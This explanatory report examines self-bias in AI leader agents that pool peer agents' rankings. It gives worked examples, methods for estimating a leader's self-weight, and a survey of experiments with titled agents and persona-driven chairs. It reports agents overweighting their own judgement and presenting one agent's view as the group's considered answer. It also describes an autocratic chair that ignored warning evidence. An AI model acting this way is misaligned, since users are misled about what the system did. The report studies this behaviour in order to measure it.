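# Self-bias in leader agents that pool their peers' rankings

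## What is a leader agent asked to do when it pools rankings?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange text while working on the same task. Each agent is a large language model with its own instructions and its own context (the text it reads before it writes). The agents often disagree, but the system has to return a single answer. Some designers combine the agents' judgements with a formula, such as a majority vote. Others appoint a leader agent, which receives the judgements of the other agents, its peers, and issues the group's final one. The leader may have already worked on the task itself, in which case it has to weigh its own judgement alongside its peers'. Self-bias is, roughly, a leader's tendency to give its own judgement too much weight.

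Suppose a leader agent and three peers have to rank five delivery routes, A to E, from fastest to slowest. Each first works alone and writes down its order, called its prior ranking, with reasons. The leader's is BCDEA, with A last because of roadworks. The peers' are ABCDE, ABDCE and ABCED, all with A first. A program then copies the peers' rankings into the leader's context, next to the leader's own, and prompts the leader to pool all four, which means combining them into one ranking by a stated or implied rule.

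The designer decides whether the leader sees the peers' reasons along with their rankings. *How to Train a Leader* (2025), which trained one model to lead a team of others, tested giving the leader the team's reasoning, the team's final answers, or both. The choice matters for self-bias because the leader always has its own reasons. If it receives only the peers' rankings, it can reread why it ranked A last but has to guess why three peers ranked A first.

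A vote count avoids this problem because it uses only the positions in each ranking, so it returns the same result whoever wrote which ranking. But it discards other information, including the agents' reasons. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, gave competition mathematics problems to small open models, three models at a time. At least one of the sampled answers was correct in 83.6% of cases, but majority voting chose a correct answer in only 72.2%. A leader that reads the agents' reasons could in principle recover some of those eleven points. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports that a judge model's ranking of the candidates could lift a correct answer that most agents had rejected, and that this depended on each rationale staying attached to its own conclusion. In the route example,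 a peer's reasons might mention that the roadworks ended on Friday, which a leader could take into account but a vote count would miss.

The closest published experiment on rankings has no leader. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), four agents privately ranked fifteen survival items after an imagined crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. At first, each agent's context held only its own answer. The program then added everyone's opening opinions and four rounds of discussion, and the agents settled the result by majority vote as equal members. This report considers the same setup, except that one member issues the ranking instead of the group voting.

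*Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) uses "leadership" in a different sense, to mean control of the discussion. The leader decides whether the team should reopen deliberation, reduce dissent or close the round, which an agent can do well without handling any rankings.

### Two pooling rules and two distances

To tell whether a leader favored its own ranking, we need to know what an impartial result would have been. Two old voting rules serve as baselines.

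The Borda count turns positions into points. In the version that Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, used to combine ranked answers, an option in position *r* out of *m* earns *m* − *r* + 1 points. With five routes, first place earns 5 and last place earns 1. Taking the leader first and then the peers:

A = 1 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 16, and B = 5 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 17.

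C gets 12, D gets 9 and E gets 6, so the Borda ranking is BACDE. Sorting by total points gives the same order as sorting by average position, so the Borda count is the natural reading of "average the rankings".

Kemeny's rule looks at pairs of options. It picks, in the definition that Hamdan (2026), in *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair*, applies to school admissions, the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements, summed over all the input rankings. For ABCDE the leader objects to A standing above each of the other four routes, Peer 2 objects to C above D, and Peer 3 objects to D above E:

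4 + 1 + 1 = 6 disagreements.

No other order does as well. The Borda ranking BACDE scores 8, because three peers object to putting B above A, while one leader objected to putting A above B.

So the two rules disagree about the fastest route, although both treat the four agents equally. The leader put A four places below B, while each of the three peers put A one place above it. Borda's rule counts places, so the leader's four outweigh the peers' combined three. Kemeny's rule counts the same opinions as three votes to one for A. A leader that returns BACDE therefore looks fair under Borda's rule but biased toward its own favourite under Kemeny's, so anyone measuring a leader's bias has to choose a rule first. Rules can disagree in other cases too. Hamdan works through one with five rankings in which six standard rules, including Borda's and Kemeny's, produce six different orders.

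Accuracy needs a measure of its own. Say that someone later times the routes and finds that the correct order is ACBDE. The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite order. For the leader's BCDEA the reversed pairs are A with each of the other four, and B with C:

4 + 1 = 5 pairs out of 10.

Kemeny's rule finds the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the input rankings, as *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

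The L1 error, which Pappu and colleagues used, adds up how far each item sits from its correct position. For the leader's ranking, with the routes taken in the order B, C, D, E, A:

2 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 8.

| Ranking | Order, fastest first | L1 error | Kendall tau distance to the correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's prior ranking | BCDEA | 8 | 5 |
| Peer 1 | ABCDE | 2 | 1 |
| Peer 2 | ABDCE | 4 | 2 |
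| Peer 3 | ABCED | 4 | 2 |
| Borda count of all four | BACDE | 4 | 2 |
| Kemeny's rule on all four | ABCDE | 2 | 1 |

With five items, the worst possible L1 error is 12 and a random shuffle averages 8, so this leader did no better than chance. With fifteen items, the worst possible error is 112. For comparison, single agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini averaged about 15 when Pappu and colleagues gave them NASA's reasoning about the lunar items.

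### Three instructions that sound alike

Designers tell leaders to "combine", "integrate" or "take into account" what the peers wrote. They use these terms interchangeably, but the terms cover at least three different instructions.

A leader told to average the rankings of four agents, including its own, should give its own ranking a weight of one quarter. Current models can do this kind of arithmetic when the rule is stated. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two users' ratings of five options and told them to maximise either the total rating or the lower of the two. The models picked the right option in all 1,500 trials. That task is smaller than ordering five routes from four rankings, and the models had no rating of their own in the pool, but the result still makes inability a weak explanation for failing to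 average. If a leader told to average repeatedly departs from the Borda ranking in the direction of its own prior ranking, something other than the instruction is setting the weights.

A leader told to "use the team's input to find the best ranking" has a different task, which is to make the ranking as accurate as possible using whatever weights achieve that. Published prompts for aggregating agents tend to set this kind of task. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) reprints an adapted version of the prompt from Mixture-of-Agents, a system that passes several models' answers to an aggregator. The aggregator must synthesise the responses, evaluate them critically because some may be wrong, and not simply replicate them. The aggregator in *Learning What to Retain* (2026) must weigh the other agents' analyses, identify errors and commit to the most reliable answer. Neither prompt mentions equal weights.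 Under such instructions, a leader that is the best ranker in the group should lean on its own ranking rather than average all the rankings equally. Pappu and colleagues went further in some conditions by naming the expert and telling the team to adopt that agent's whole ranking as a baseline, change it only for a stated reason, and "[a]void compromising or averaging".

The wording of the prompt can also favor the agent's own answer before the agent compares it with the others. In the *Attention-MoA* (2026) prompt, an agent sees "your previous answer", then other models' "suggestions", and has to refine its answer using whatever is reasonable in the suggestions. This treats the agent's own answer as the draft and the other answers as comments on it, so an agent can follow the prompt well while changing little.

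An instruction to "decide after hearing the others" gives the leader authority but no rule to follow and no target to aim for. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a surgical department of seven agents in which the chair alone rules on each case after reading the whole discussion. In the version without a persona, the chair's prompt left the method open: "Run it as you see fit." That chair made no ranking beforehand, so it had nothing of its own to favour. Given the same instruction, the route leader could read its three peers' rankings, return its own ranking, BCDEA, unchanged, and still have complied fully.

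Du's results suggest that models don't consistently treat "combine these" as "average these". When the user left the choice of rule to the model, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the highest total on the synthetic ratings in 79.2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 52.8% and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 81.0%. In a separate test that named no rule, rerunning the identical prompt changed the chosen option in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. The same models had made no mistakes with a stated rule. If a leader favours its own ranking under an open instruction, an observer therefore can't fault it for departing from the average, because nobody asked for the average. The observer has to show that favouring its own ranking made the result less accurate.

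### What counts as self-bias

The definition of self-bias includes that requirement. A leader's self-weight is the share of the final ranking that is due to its own prior ranking. It ranges from 0 to 1 and takes some work to estimate. The warranted weight is the self-weight that would make the final ranking most accurate, given everyone's errors and how much they coincide. Self-bias is a self-weight above the warranted weight.

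A single case can't establish self-bias. The route leader was badly wrong about A, but it may be the best of the four on most days, and if the correct order had been BCDEA, the same insistence would have been right. The definition also separates self-bias from disobedience. A leader told to average that gives itself a weight of 0.4 when its accuracy would justify 0.5 has disobeyed its instruction but has no self-bias. If a leader told to find the best ranking gives itself 0.4 when its accuracy would justify only 0.2, it has self-bias even though its prompt doesn't forbid that weight.

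Self-preference is one of three similar effects that are easy to mistake for a leader's self-bias. It is a model's tendency, when judging texts, to score its own output above equally good output by others. Gao and colleagues observed it when they had six models from the GPT-4o and Claude 3 families rank unnamed answers to the same question, including each model's own. Self-preference is about a piece of writing, but a leader can overweight its prior ranking even when that ranking is only five letters and has no style to favour. Self-preference may well add to the effect when the leader rereads its own reasons.

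Pooling rankings doesn't require the leader to change its mind. It could still rate A the slowest route and correctly report that A comes second when the rankings are averaged. Self-bias affects the group's output, whereas stubbornness in debate concerns an agent's own opinion, and a stubborn member of a four-agent team that decides by majority vote still controls only one vote.

Sycophancy toward peers works against self-bias, because the agent adopts another agent's view simply because that agent holds it, however good or bad the reasons. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied a "representative agent" that reads five peers' answers and rationales and issues the final answer. They used older models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5. The agent's accuracy dropped sharply once three of the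 five peers argued for a wrong answer. Those peers also supplied arguments, so the drop may reflect persuasion as well as deference. A model that tends to yield to peers can still have self-bias. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) used conditions that hid a model's first answer from it, to separate the effect of that answer from the effect of advice. It found that models favored their earlier choice but also reacted to opposing advice more strongly than an ideal Bayesian observer would. Averaged over many cases, the two biases could cancel out, so the leader would look well balanced while getting individual cases wrong in both directions.

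Four agents cost at least four times as much to run as one, even before the leader reads anything. If the leader's self-weight is close to 1, the user pays for four agents and gets one agent's opinion. In the route example, that opinion has an L1 error of 8, while the Borda ranking, which takes a few lines of code to compute, has an error of 4. The user is also unlikely to notice, since in systems like the one Ko and colleagues describe, the user deals only with the leader, which presents its answer as the group's considered view. Repeating the run may not expose the problem either. According to Bai and colleagues, some clinical systems measure their reliability by whether repeated runs agree, and a leader that returns the same prior ranking every time would pass that test.

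## How much weight does the leader give its own ranking, and how much is too much?

Repeated runs can't reveal a leader's self-weight, but comparing its final ranking with the rankings that went into it can. A simple way to do this is to treat the final ranking as a mixture. For each item, take the position the leader gave it beforehand and the average position the peers gave it, and suppose that

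final position = *w* × leader's position + (1 − *w*) × peers' mean position.

Here *w* is the self-weight. With three peers, setting it to 0.25 and sorting the items by the result gives the Borda ranking.

Take the delivery routes on another day, when the correct order is ABCDE. The leader's prior ranking is CAEBD, with an L1 error of 8. The peers do much better, with ABDCE (error 2), BACDE (2) and ABCDE (0). At equal weights the mixture gives

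A 1.50, B 2.25, C 2.75, D 4.00, E 4.50,

so the final ranking is ABCDE and the leader's mistakes vanish. With a self-weight of 0.6 the same rankings give

A 1.73, C 1.93, B 3.07, E 3.80, D 4.47,

and the final ranking is ACBED, with an error of 4.

### Recovering the weight

An observer sees the four prior rankings and ACBED, and has to work backwards to *w*. For a single item this is easy. The peers put route B at 1.67 on average, the leader put it at 4, and it ended up at 3:

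(3 − 1.67) / (4 − 1.67) = 0.57.

Psychologists who study how people take advice measure "weight of advice", which is the distance a person moved from their initial judgement divided by the distance between that judgement and the advice. It equals one minus the self-weight, so for route B it is 0.43. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) report in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* that experiments on advice-taking support modelling it as a weighted average. Their own 69 participants kept about a third of the weight on their initial forecast when they saw two AI recommendations.

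Human forecasting experiments usually ask for one number at a time. A ranking has several positions, and each can imply a different self-weight:

| Route | Leader's position | Peers' mean | Final position | Self-weight implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.33 | 1 | −0.50 |
| B | 4 | 1.67 | 3 | 0.57 |
| C | 1 | 3.33 | 2 | 0.57 |
| D | 5 | 3.67 | 5 | 1.00 |
| E | 3 | 5.00 | 4 | 0.50 |

Least squares picks the one value of *w* that makes the squared gaps between the predicted and actual final positions add up to as little as possible. Writing *l*, *m* and *f* for the leader's position, the peers' mean and the final position, the solution is

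*w* = Σ(*l* − *m*)(*f* − *m*) / Σ(*l* − *m*)² = 9.78 / 17.11 = 4/7, or about 0.57.

This is an average of the weights in the last column, with each route counting in proportion to the squared distance between the leader and the peers on that route. Route A's strange −0.50 barely affects the average because the leader and the peers nearly agreed about A.

The leader used 0.6 and the fit recovered 0.57. The difference comes from rounding, since a ranking has no position 1.73. In fact a whole range of self-weights produces the same ranking:

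| Self-weight the leader used | Final ranking | L1 error | Self-weight the fit recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | ABCDE | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.36 to 0.40 | ACBDE | 2 | 0.38 |
| 0.40 to 0.67 | ACBED | 4 | 0.57 |
| 0.67 to 0.77 | CABED | 6 | 0.75 |
| Above 0.77 | CAEBD | 8 | 1.00 |

So the fit would give a perfectly impartial leader a self-weight of 0.10 here, as if it had undervalued its own ranking, and a leader that gave its peers a fifth of the weight would look as if it had ignored them. Longer rankings lose less to rounding, and some of these errors should cancel over many tasks. An observer can also check the method by running the fit on artificial leaders with known self-weights.

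### One round or many

The mixture above is also a single step of a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974, in which the members of a group repeatedly replace their opinions with weighted averages of everyone's. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) analyses a version in which each agent keeps a share *z* of its current opinion and takes the remaining 1 − *z* from its neighbours. For a leader that pools once and weights its peers equally, *z* is the self-weight.

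Over many rounds, the leader's influence on the consensus can differ from the weight it gives itself. Suppose four agents repeatedly exchange rankings and update their own. In every round, the peers weight all four rankings equally, while the leader gives its own a weight of 0.6. By Como and colleagues' formula, the leader's prior ranking then makes up about 38% of the eventual consensus, because the leader gradually absorbs its peers' rankings. But if the leader never changes its ranking and the others keep updating theirs, the whole group ends up with the leader's ranking.

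When the agents talk before the leader pools their rankings, the peers' latest rankings already partly reflect the leader's. A leader that gave all the latest rankings equal weight would look impartial, even though its initial ranking had influenced the result twice, once directly and once through its peers. The fit that estimates the leader's weight on its own ranking should therefore use the rankings that every agent wrote down before any discussion.

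### How much weight is warranted?

Whether 0.6 is too much depends on how accurate the leader is. Suppose that each agent's errors average out to zero over many tasks, and that the leader's errors are unrelated to its peers'. Let *L* be the variance of the leader's error (its average squared size) and *P* the variance of the error in the peers' mean. The mixture's error variance is then

*w*²*L* + (1 − *w*)²*P*.

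A higher *w* lets in more of the leader's error and less of the peers'. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, at *wL* = (1 − *w*)*P*, which gives

warranted weight = *P* / (*P* + *L*).

If the leader and its three peers are equally good, with an error variance of 1 each, averaging the peers' rankings cuts their error variance to 1/3. The leader's ranking then warrants a weight of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25, the same as each peer's. To warrant a weight of 0.6, the leader would need an error variance of 2/9, which means its typical error would have to be less than half of a peer's.

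Como and colleagues prove the general version of this result, in which peers can differ in quality and each agent's best weight is inversely proportional to its error variance. The simpler formula assumes that the leader averages its peers equally, so it can overstate the leader's best weight when one peer is outstanding and the leader could have relied mainly on that peer.

In a group of four equally good, independent agents, a leader that gives its own ranking a weight of 0.6 raises the error variance from 0.25, the value under equal weights, to 0.41. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, express this kind of loss as an effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. With 0.6 for the leader and 0.133 for each peer, the effective sample size is 2.4, so the group is about as accurate as two and a half equally weighted agents.

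The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for language models, since agents that run on the same model may well make the same mistakes. Suppose the three peers' errors correlate at 0.5 with one another but not with the leader's, as could happen if a designer runs the leader on one model and all the peers on another. The variance of the peers' average is then 2/3 instead of 1/3. The leader's warranted weight rises from 0.25 to 0.4, not because it has become more accurate but because its errors are independent of the peers'. An observer who took 0.25 as the fair share would wrongly accuse the leader of bias for using the higher weight.

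If the leader shares its peers' errors, its advantage disappears. With *c* for the covariance between the leader's error and the error in the peers' mean, the formula becomes

warranted weight = (*P* − *c*) / (*P* + *L* − 2*c*).

When all four agents are equally good and their errors are equally correlated, at 0.5 or any other value below 1, the best weight for the leader's own ranking is 0.25. The best weight can even be negative, as when the leader's typical error is twice a peer's and its errors correlate at 0.5 with everyone's. If negative weights aren't allowed, that leader does best to give its own ranking no weight.

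Rankings only roughly fit these assumptions. For example, an agent can't rank the fastest route too high, so its errors about that route can't average out to zero. But the observer can estimate the warranted weight without assuming anything about the errors if the correct ranking is known for enough tasks.

### Comparing influence with accuracy

Least squares estimates the self-weight when the target is the leader's final positions. Repeating the fit with the correct positions as the target estimates the weight that would have brought the mixture closest to the truth in squared distance. This second weight depends on the leader's skill, the peers' skill and any overlap in their errors. In the worked example it is 0.10, while the self-weight is 0.57.

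That gap might be bad luck on one day. To check, the observer sums the formula's numerator and denominator separately over, say, a hundred tasks before dividing, then compares the two weights. Resampling the tasks shows how much of the gap could be due to chance. Since L1 error isn't squared, it's also worth pooling the prior rankings at a series of self-weights from 0 to 1 to see which gives the lowest average L1 error.

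Almost any leader would look biased if we checked whether it stuck to its prior ranking only on tasks where that ranking was bad. The warranted weight is bound to be low on tasks picked for the leader's mistakes.

Research on models as judges of text has had to deal with the same confusion between bias and quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, studied what they call self-bias, which is self-preference in the sense used here. A judge that gives its own answers high marks may be biased, or its answers may be better. Their regression separates the two with the help of human ratings:

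judge's score = judge's general leniency + sensitivity × human score + bonus for its own text.

The full version adds a bonus for texts by models from the same family and an adjustment for the quality being scored, such as helpfulness or conciseness. In the paper's example, the sensitivity is 0.8 and the bonus for the judge's own texts is 0.25, so if humans rate two texts at 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40. If the judge's own texts are mostly worse than the others, the bonus offsets their lower quality and the average scores look fair. If they are mostly better, the raw difference in average scores exaggerates the bias.

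Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this to nine models' answers to 596 prompts, with three human raters per answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, Llama 3 8B marked its own down, and two older Claude models showed almost no effect. The bonuses were small, but about as large as the 0.02 difference in score between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they could change which of the two scored higher. All nine models are now old, so these values are weak evidence about current ones.

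The method carries over to leaders better than the numbers do. It relies on accurate human ratings, but the raters' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Delivery times are a much firmer basis for ranking routes. GPT and Claude judges also favoured texts by related models, so a leader might favour peers that run on a model related to its own. The fit above would miss this because it treats the peers as a group. Fitting a separate weight for each peer would show it, but would require more tasks.

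### What can mislead the fit

If the leader and its peers agree, the formula divides zero by zero and *w* could be anything. The estimate is hardly better when they nearly agree. If the leader's ranking is ABDCE and all the peers' rankings are ABCDE, the final ranking is likely to be one of those two, and the fit sets *w* to 1 if it is the leader's and 0 if it is the peers'. A leader with a self-weight of 0.45 would get an estimate of 0. Easy tasks, on which everyone is nearly right, therefore reveal little about self-bias, however many the observer collects.

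The fit also assumes that the leader averages positions. In the earlier roadworks example, the Borda ranking yields a fitted self-weight of 0.26, close to the true value of 0.25, but the ranking from Kemeny's rule yields 0.01. So a leader that counted pairwise votes would seem to have ignored its own ranking. Before concluding that a leader gives its own ranking too little or too much weight, the observer should run the fit on the output of whichever rule the prompt named.

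The order of the rankings in the prompt can also produce what looks like self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the order of two texts affected a judge's scores. If the program always lists the leader's ranking first, and the model tends to favour whatever comes first, the fitted weight for the leader's own ranking will include this order effect. Shuffling the order from run to run removes the problem and takes little effort.

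A harder case is a leader that doesn't pool at all. When told to combine four rankings, it may solve the problem again instead. Since it is the same model with the same information, it will probably produce something like its prior ranking, and the fitted self-weight will be close to 1 even though the leader never consulted that ranking. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found a related effect when they fitted self-weights to groups of models discussing contested topics. Adding a constant pull toward an opinion that depended on the model and the topic reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%.

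To detect this, the observer can have the same model rank the items again without showing it anyone's ranking, and add the result to the fit as a third input. If the new ranking takes over most of the weight, the leader is probably redoing the task. Either way, the user gets an answer that leans too heavily on one agent's judgement, but removing the leader's prior ranking from its context would do little if the leader can produce it again.

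Probine and colleagues also caution that their fitted self-weights depend on how often they sampled the discussion. An agent changes less in a minute than in an hour, so its self-weight per minute is higher. The fitted values therefore can't be compared with those of a leader that pools once.

### The swap test

A more direct way to separate ownership from content is to tell the leader that a peer's ranking is its own. The program collects all four prior rankings as usual. It then opens a fresh context for the leader, labels a peer's ranking "your ranking", and lists the leader's real one among the peers'. The rest of the prompt stays the same.

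In the worked example, the program might swap the labels on the leader's CAEBD and on ABDCE. A leader that gives 0.6 to whatever carries its label would then return ABCDE, while one that gives 0.6 to CAEBD because it finds that order convincing would still return ACBED. Both leaders returned ACBED with the true labels, so only the swap tells them apart. Over many tasks, the observer fits one weight for the label and another for the leader's real prior ranking to see how much of its preference comes from each.

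Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that researchers can create many other judging biases artificially by altering a text, but not self-bias. This is easier with a bare ranking, which has no style to reveal its author, but harder when the ranking comes with reasons. If the leader receives ABDCE labelled as its own ranking, along with an argument for putting C first, it has to deal with the contradiction as well as the label. The reasons should either stay out of the prompt or move with the ranking they support, though the leader may then still recognise its own way of arguing.

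A leader's preference for the ranking labeled as its own isn't always a mistake. A leader that is usually the best ranker has good reason to trust a ranking it believes is its own, and in the swap test that belief is false. The test therefore explains where a high self-weight comes from, but to tell whether the weight is too high, we still have to compare it with the warranted weight.

### Influence and contribution

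Liu and colleagues try to predict who influences whom from the structure of the system, without fitting anything to its answers. Their "realised-influence operator" is a table of how strongly each agent should affect each other agent. They multiply the share of a reader's incoming material that comes from each source by that source's "social power", which is higher if widely read agents read it. A setting for attention width then makes influence more concentrated or more even. If a reader sees three sources equally often, and their social powers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an attention width of 1 leaves those shares as they are. A width of 0.5 squares them and rescales, so the strongest source gets about two-thirds of the influence. A very large width gives each source a third.

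The operator is a prediction, which Liu and colleagues check against what the agents later write. When groups of Qwen2.5 models made numerical estimates, their answers were close to the predicted averages (the predictions explained 74% of the variation). In the group problems, though, the software used the operator to choose which peers' messages each agent saw, so those experiments show more about the effect of filtering messages than about how a model divides its attention when it sees them all. For a leader, the operator describes how peers share whatever influence the leader leaves them. The influence of an agent's own initial belief is a separate term, which Liu and colleagues had to fit to the agents' behaviour.

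Other researchers measure how much each agent contributes to the result. *Leave-one-out* attribution removes an agent, runs the system again and records the change in its score. Shapley values average this change over every possible subset of agents, which takes more computation. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared such methods on tasks from programming to office work, mostly with teams running GPT-5.4. On a planning task in which one agent coordinated the rest, removing agents concentrated the credit on the coordinator. Replacing each agent's model while keeping its role spread the credit much more evenly.

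A leader will look indispensable if the observer removes it, because nobody else issues the final ranking. To learn about self-bias, the observer should keep the leader and remove only its prior ranking. In the worked example, a leader with a self-weight of 0.6 would then return ABCDE instead of ACBED, and the error would fall from 4 to 0. Its prior ranking had the most influence of the four and made the result worse.

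The observer has to run the system again. Lu and colleagues also tried asking a model to judge what would have happened without a given agent, which takes far less compute, but on the planning task the guesses about whether the run would succeed were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases. Most of these errors were predictions of success where the real run failed, and stronger judges weren't reliably better.

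Leave-one-out can give agents too little credit when they overlap. In the office tasks, two agents had the same role, so removing either one changed little, and the method gave most agents almost no credit. The same thing happens with rankings. If the program drops the third peer, whose ranking was perfect, and the leader keeps its self-weight of 0.6, the final ranking is still ACBED, so the method gives no credit to the most accurate agent in the group.

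Whether the leader gives its own ranking too much weight can also depend on how the result is scored. Lu and colleagues found that, in a medical team running on GPT-5-mini, the agents' order of importance for diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of their order for ethical reasoning. If the leader returns ACBED, a user who needs all five routes in order is worse off, but one who only wants the fastest route is unaffected because A still comes first. That second user would get a wrong answer only if the leader's self-weight passed two-thirds.

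## What happened in experiments where one agent had the final say?

No published experiment appears to have tested directly for self-bias in a leader agent that pools its peers' rankings with its own. The evidence comes from experiments that share some features of that setup.

Two of these experiments resemble a test of self-bias in a leader that pools its peers' rankings. In *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), group members each ranked survival items, discussed their approach and elected a leader to rank items on everyone's behalf. But the leader did a new, similar task instead of pooling the members' existing rankings, and the study was about whom the groups elected. *Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024) measured a leader's reliability separately from its influence, which any test of self-bias also has to do. But that leader was the Sheriff in the party game Werewolf, which influenced how other players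 decided and had no rankings to combine.

Four other experiments gave one agent an authoritative title, a persona, a central position in a network, or the job of answering for the group. That agent never committed to an answer before seeing what others thought, so these experiments can't show how a leader treats its own prior ranking, but they give some idea of when a deciding agent yields to others.

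### An agent with a title

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, had two agents discuss which of two texts was better. One agent was called "General Public". The other had one of nine titles, three for each of three kinds of power that psychologists distinguish: formal office (Judge, Foreman, Management), personal standing (Supervisor, Leader, Mentor) and expertise (Specialist, Expert, Attorney). The rest of the prompt was the same for every title. The agents ran on GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1 and talked for 12 turns about each of 140 pairs of texts, with General Public speaking first.

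At set points the program asked the agents to score both texts out of ten, without adding the scores to the conversation. General Public gave scores after its opening message and at turns 4, 8 and 12, while the titled agent gave them only once, after its first reply. When the titled agent was called Leader, GPT-4o's General Public initially agreed with its choice on 62.5% of the texts in the FairEval dataset, and on 68.8% by turn 4. With DeepSeek R1, agreement rose from 81.3% to 96.3%. Agreement changed little after turn 4.

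Choi and colleagues conclude that authority worked mainly through the titled agent holding its position while the untitled one moved. A second experiment suggests this explanation rather than deference to authority. They took conversations between two General Public agents, gave the second speaker a title without changing any messages, and collected the scores again. GPT-4o's two agents agreed from the start on 91.3% of the FairEval texts when neither had a title, and on 70.0% when the second speaker was called Leader. The first speaker gave its opening score before the other agent had replied, so the drop most likely comes from the second speaker, which agreed less with what it had just read once it had a title.

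Saying that the titled agent was "holding" its choice is partly an inference, because the researchers recorded that choice only once and never checked whether it stayed the same. They observed less initial agreement in pairs with a titled agent. This drop did not appear for DeepSeek R1 on the second dataset, Topical-Chat, where the untitled pair started at 86.7% agreement and the titled pairs at 85.0% to 91.7%.

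The title also doesn't seem to have made the agent more persuasive. After 12 turns on FairEval, GPT-4o's General Public agreed with the second speaker on 97.5% of the texts when that speaker had no title and on 70.0% when that speaker was called Leader. This hardly matters for a leader with the final say, since it doesn't have to persuade anyone. But if a title makes such a leader less responsive to its peers, that directly changes the group's answer.

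Choi and colleagues also report that formal office had a weaker effect than expertise or personal standing. In their table, GPT-4o's agreement on FairEval rose by turn 4 by an average of 1.6 points for formal office, 8.4 for personal standing and 7.9 for expertise. (Their text gives 2.8, 7.5 and 7.2, which leads to the same conclusion.) The pattern is much less clear for DeepSeek R1, whose average rises on FairEval were 10.4, 11.7 and 10.4 points respectively. On Topical-Chat, formal office had the largest rise for DeepSeek R1, although agreement there was already near 100%. So it's plausible that calling an agent "Expert" affects a discussion more than calling it "Judge", but the evidence is mostly from one old model.

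GPT-4o's titled agents gave both texts the same score in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the title and dataset, while DeepSeek R1's did so in at most 6%. General Public moved toward the titled agent when that agent had favored one text, and away from it when that agent had scored the texts equally. A leader that has written down a full ranking has favored one item in every pair.

The experiment didn't test a leader pooling rankings. The titled agent had only one peer, wasn't told to combine anything and couldn't decide for both. It also always spoke second, which may have helped it. When agents negotiated a budget in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), later speakers had more influence on the final version. Choi and colleagues chose a task without a correct answer so that agents wouldn't converge merely because one answer was right. This makes social influence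 easier to see, but it leaves no way to calculate how much weight each agent's answer deserved.

### A chair with a persona

Bai and colleagues simulated a surgical department whose chair had the final say. The 20 cases were published reports of patients with a compressed spinal cord in the neck. Five agents, including a radiologist and a neurologist, reported on each case once, and the program replayed their statements word for word in every run. A deputy and the rehabilitation physician then argued about the options, and the chair ruled. Only the prompts of the chair and its deputy changed between conditions, so differences in the evidence couldn't explain differences in the rulings.

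A neutral chair, with no prescribed way of running the meeting, ruled to operate immediately in 57% of runs. An autocratic chair did so in 93% and an avoidant one in 2%. The personas mainly changed the timing, because the chair intended surgery sooner or later in at least 88% of rulings under every persona. These results come from DeepSeek V4 Pro. When Bai and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra for the chair and deputy on ten of the cases, the autocratic persona raised the rate of immediate surgery by 30 percentage points and the avoidant one lowered it by 50.

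The two extreme personas also made the chair look more reliable. All three runs on a case gave the same ruling in 50% of cases when the chair was neutral, 85% when it was autocratic and 90% when it was avoidant. But the autocratic chair ruled to operate in 93% of runs, so its three rulings would match by chance in about 81% of cases. The chance figure is 86% for the avoidant chair and only 25% for the neutral one. Agreement rose because each extreme persona led the chair to give nearly every case the same ruling.

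One patient was a 75-year-old man whose walking was getting worse. His scans showed pressure on the spinal cord and signs of excess fluid in the brain. The neutral chair reached a different conclusion in each of three runs, while the autocratic chair ordered the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. The real surgeons also operated on the neck first, but his walking kept getting worse and they later had to drain the fluid.

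The autocratic result partly reflects the prompt, which told the chair to rule quickly and reject objections. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second prompt that described only the chair's character. It described a chair whose self-esteem depended on being right and who tended to stop weighing evidence once it had formed a view. This stubborn character still made the chair commit sooner, with a ruling to operate immediately in 77.5% of runs, but did not make it overlook more evidence. The chair left about half of the neurologist's warning signs unaddressed, the same share as the neutral chair, whereas the chair with explicit rules ignored 72%. However, it had no earlier answer to defend, so the experiment was a limited test of its stubbornness.

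The consultative chair is the most relevant to pooling. Its instructions were to ask at least two junior colleagues for their opinion and to revise its plan when an objection had merit. The deputy raised 6.2 objections per run under this chair, compared with 3.4 under the neutral chair. Yet the consultative chair decided to operate immediately in 52% of runs, compared with 57% for the neutral chair, a difference that could be due to chance.

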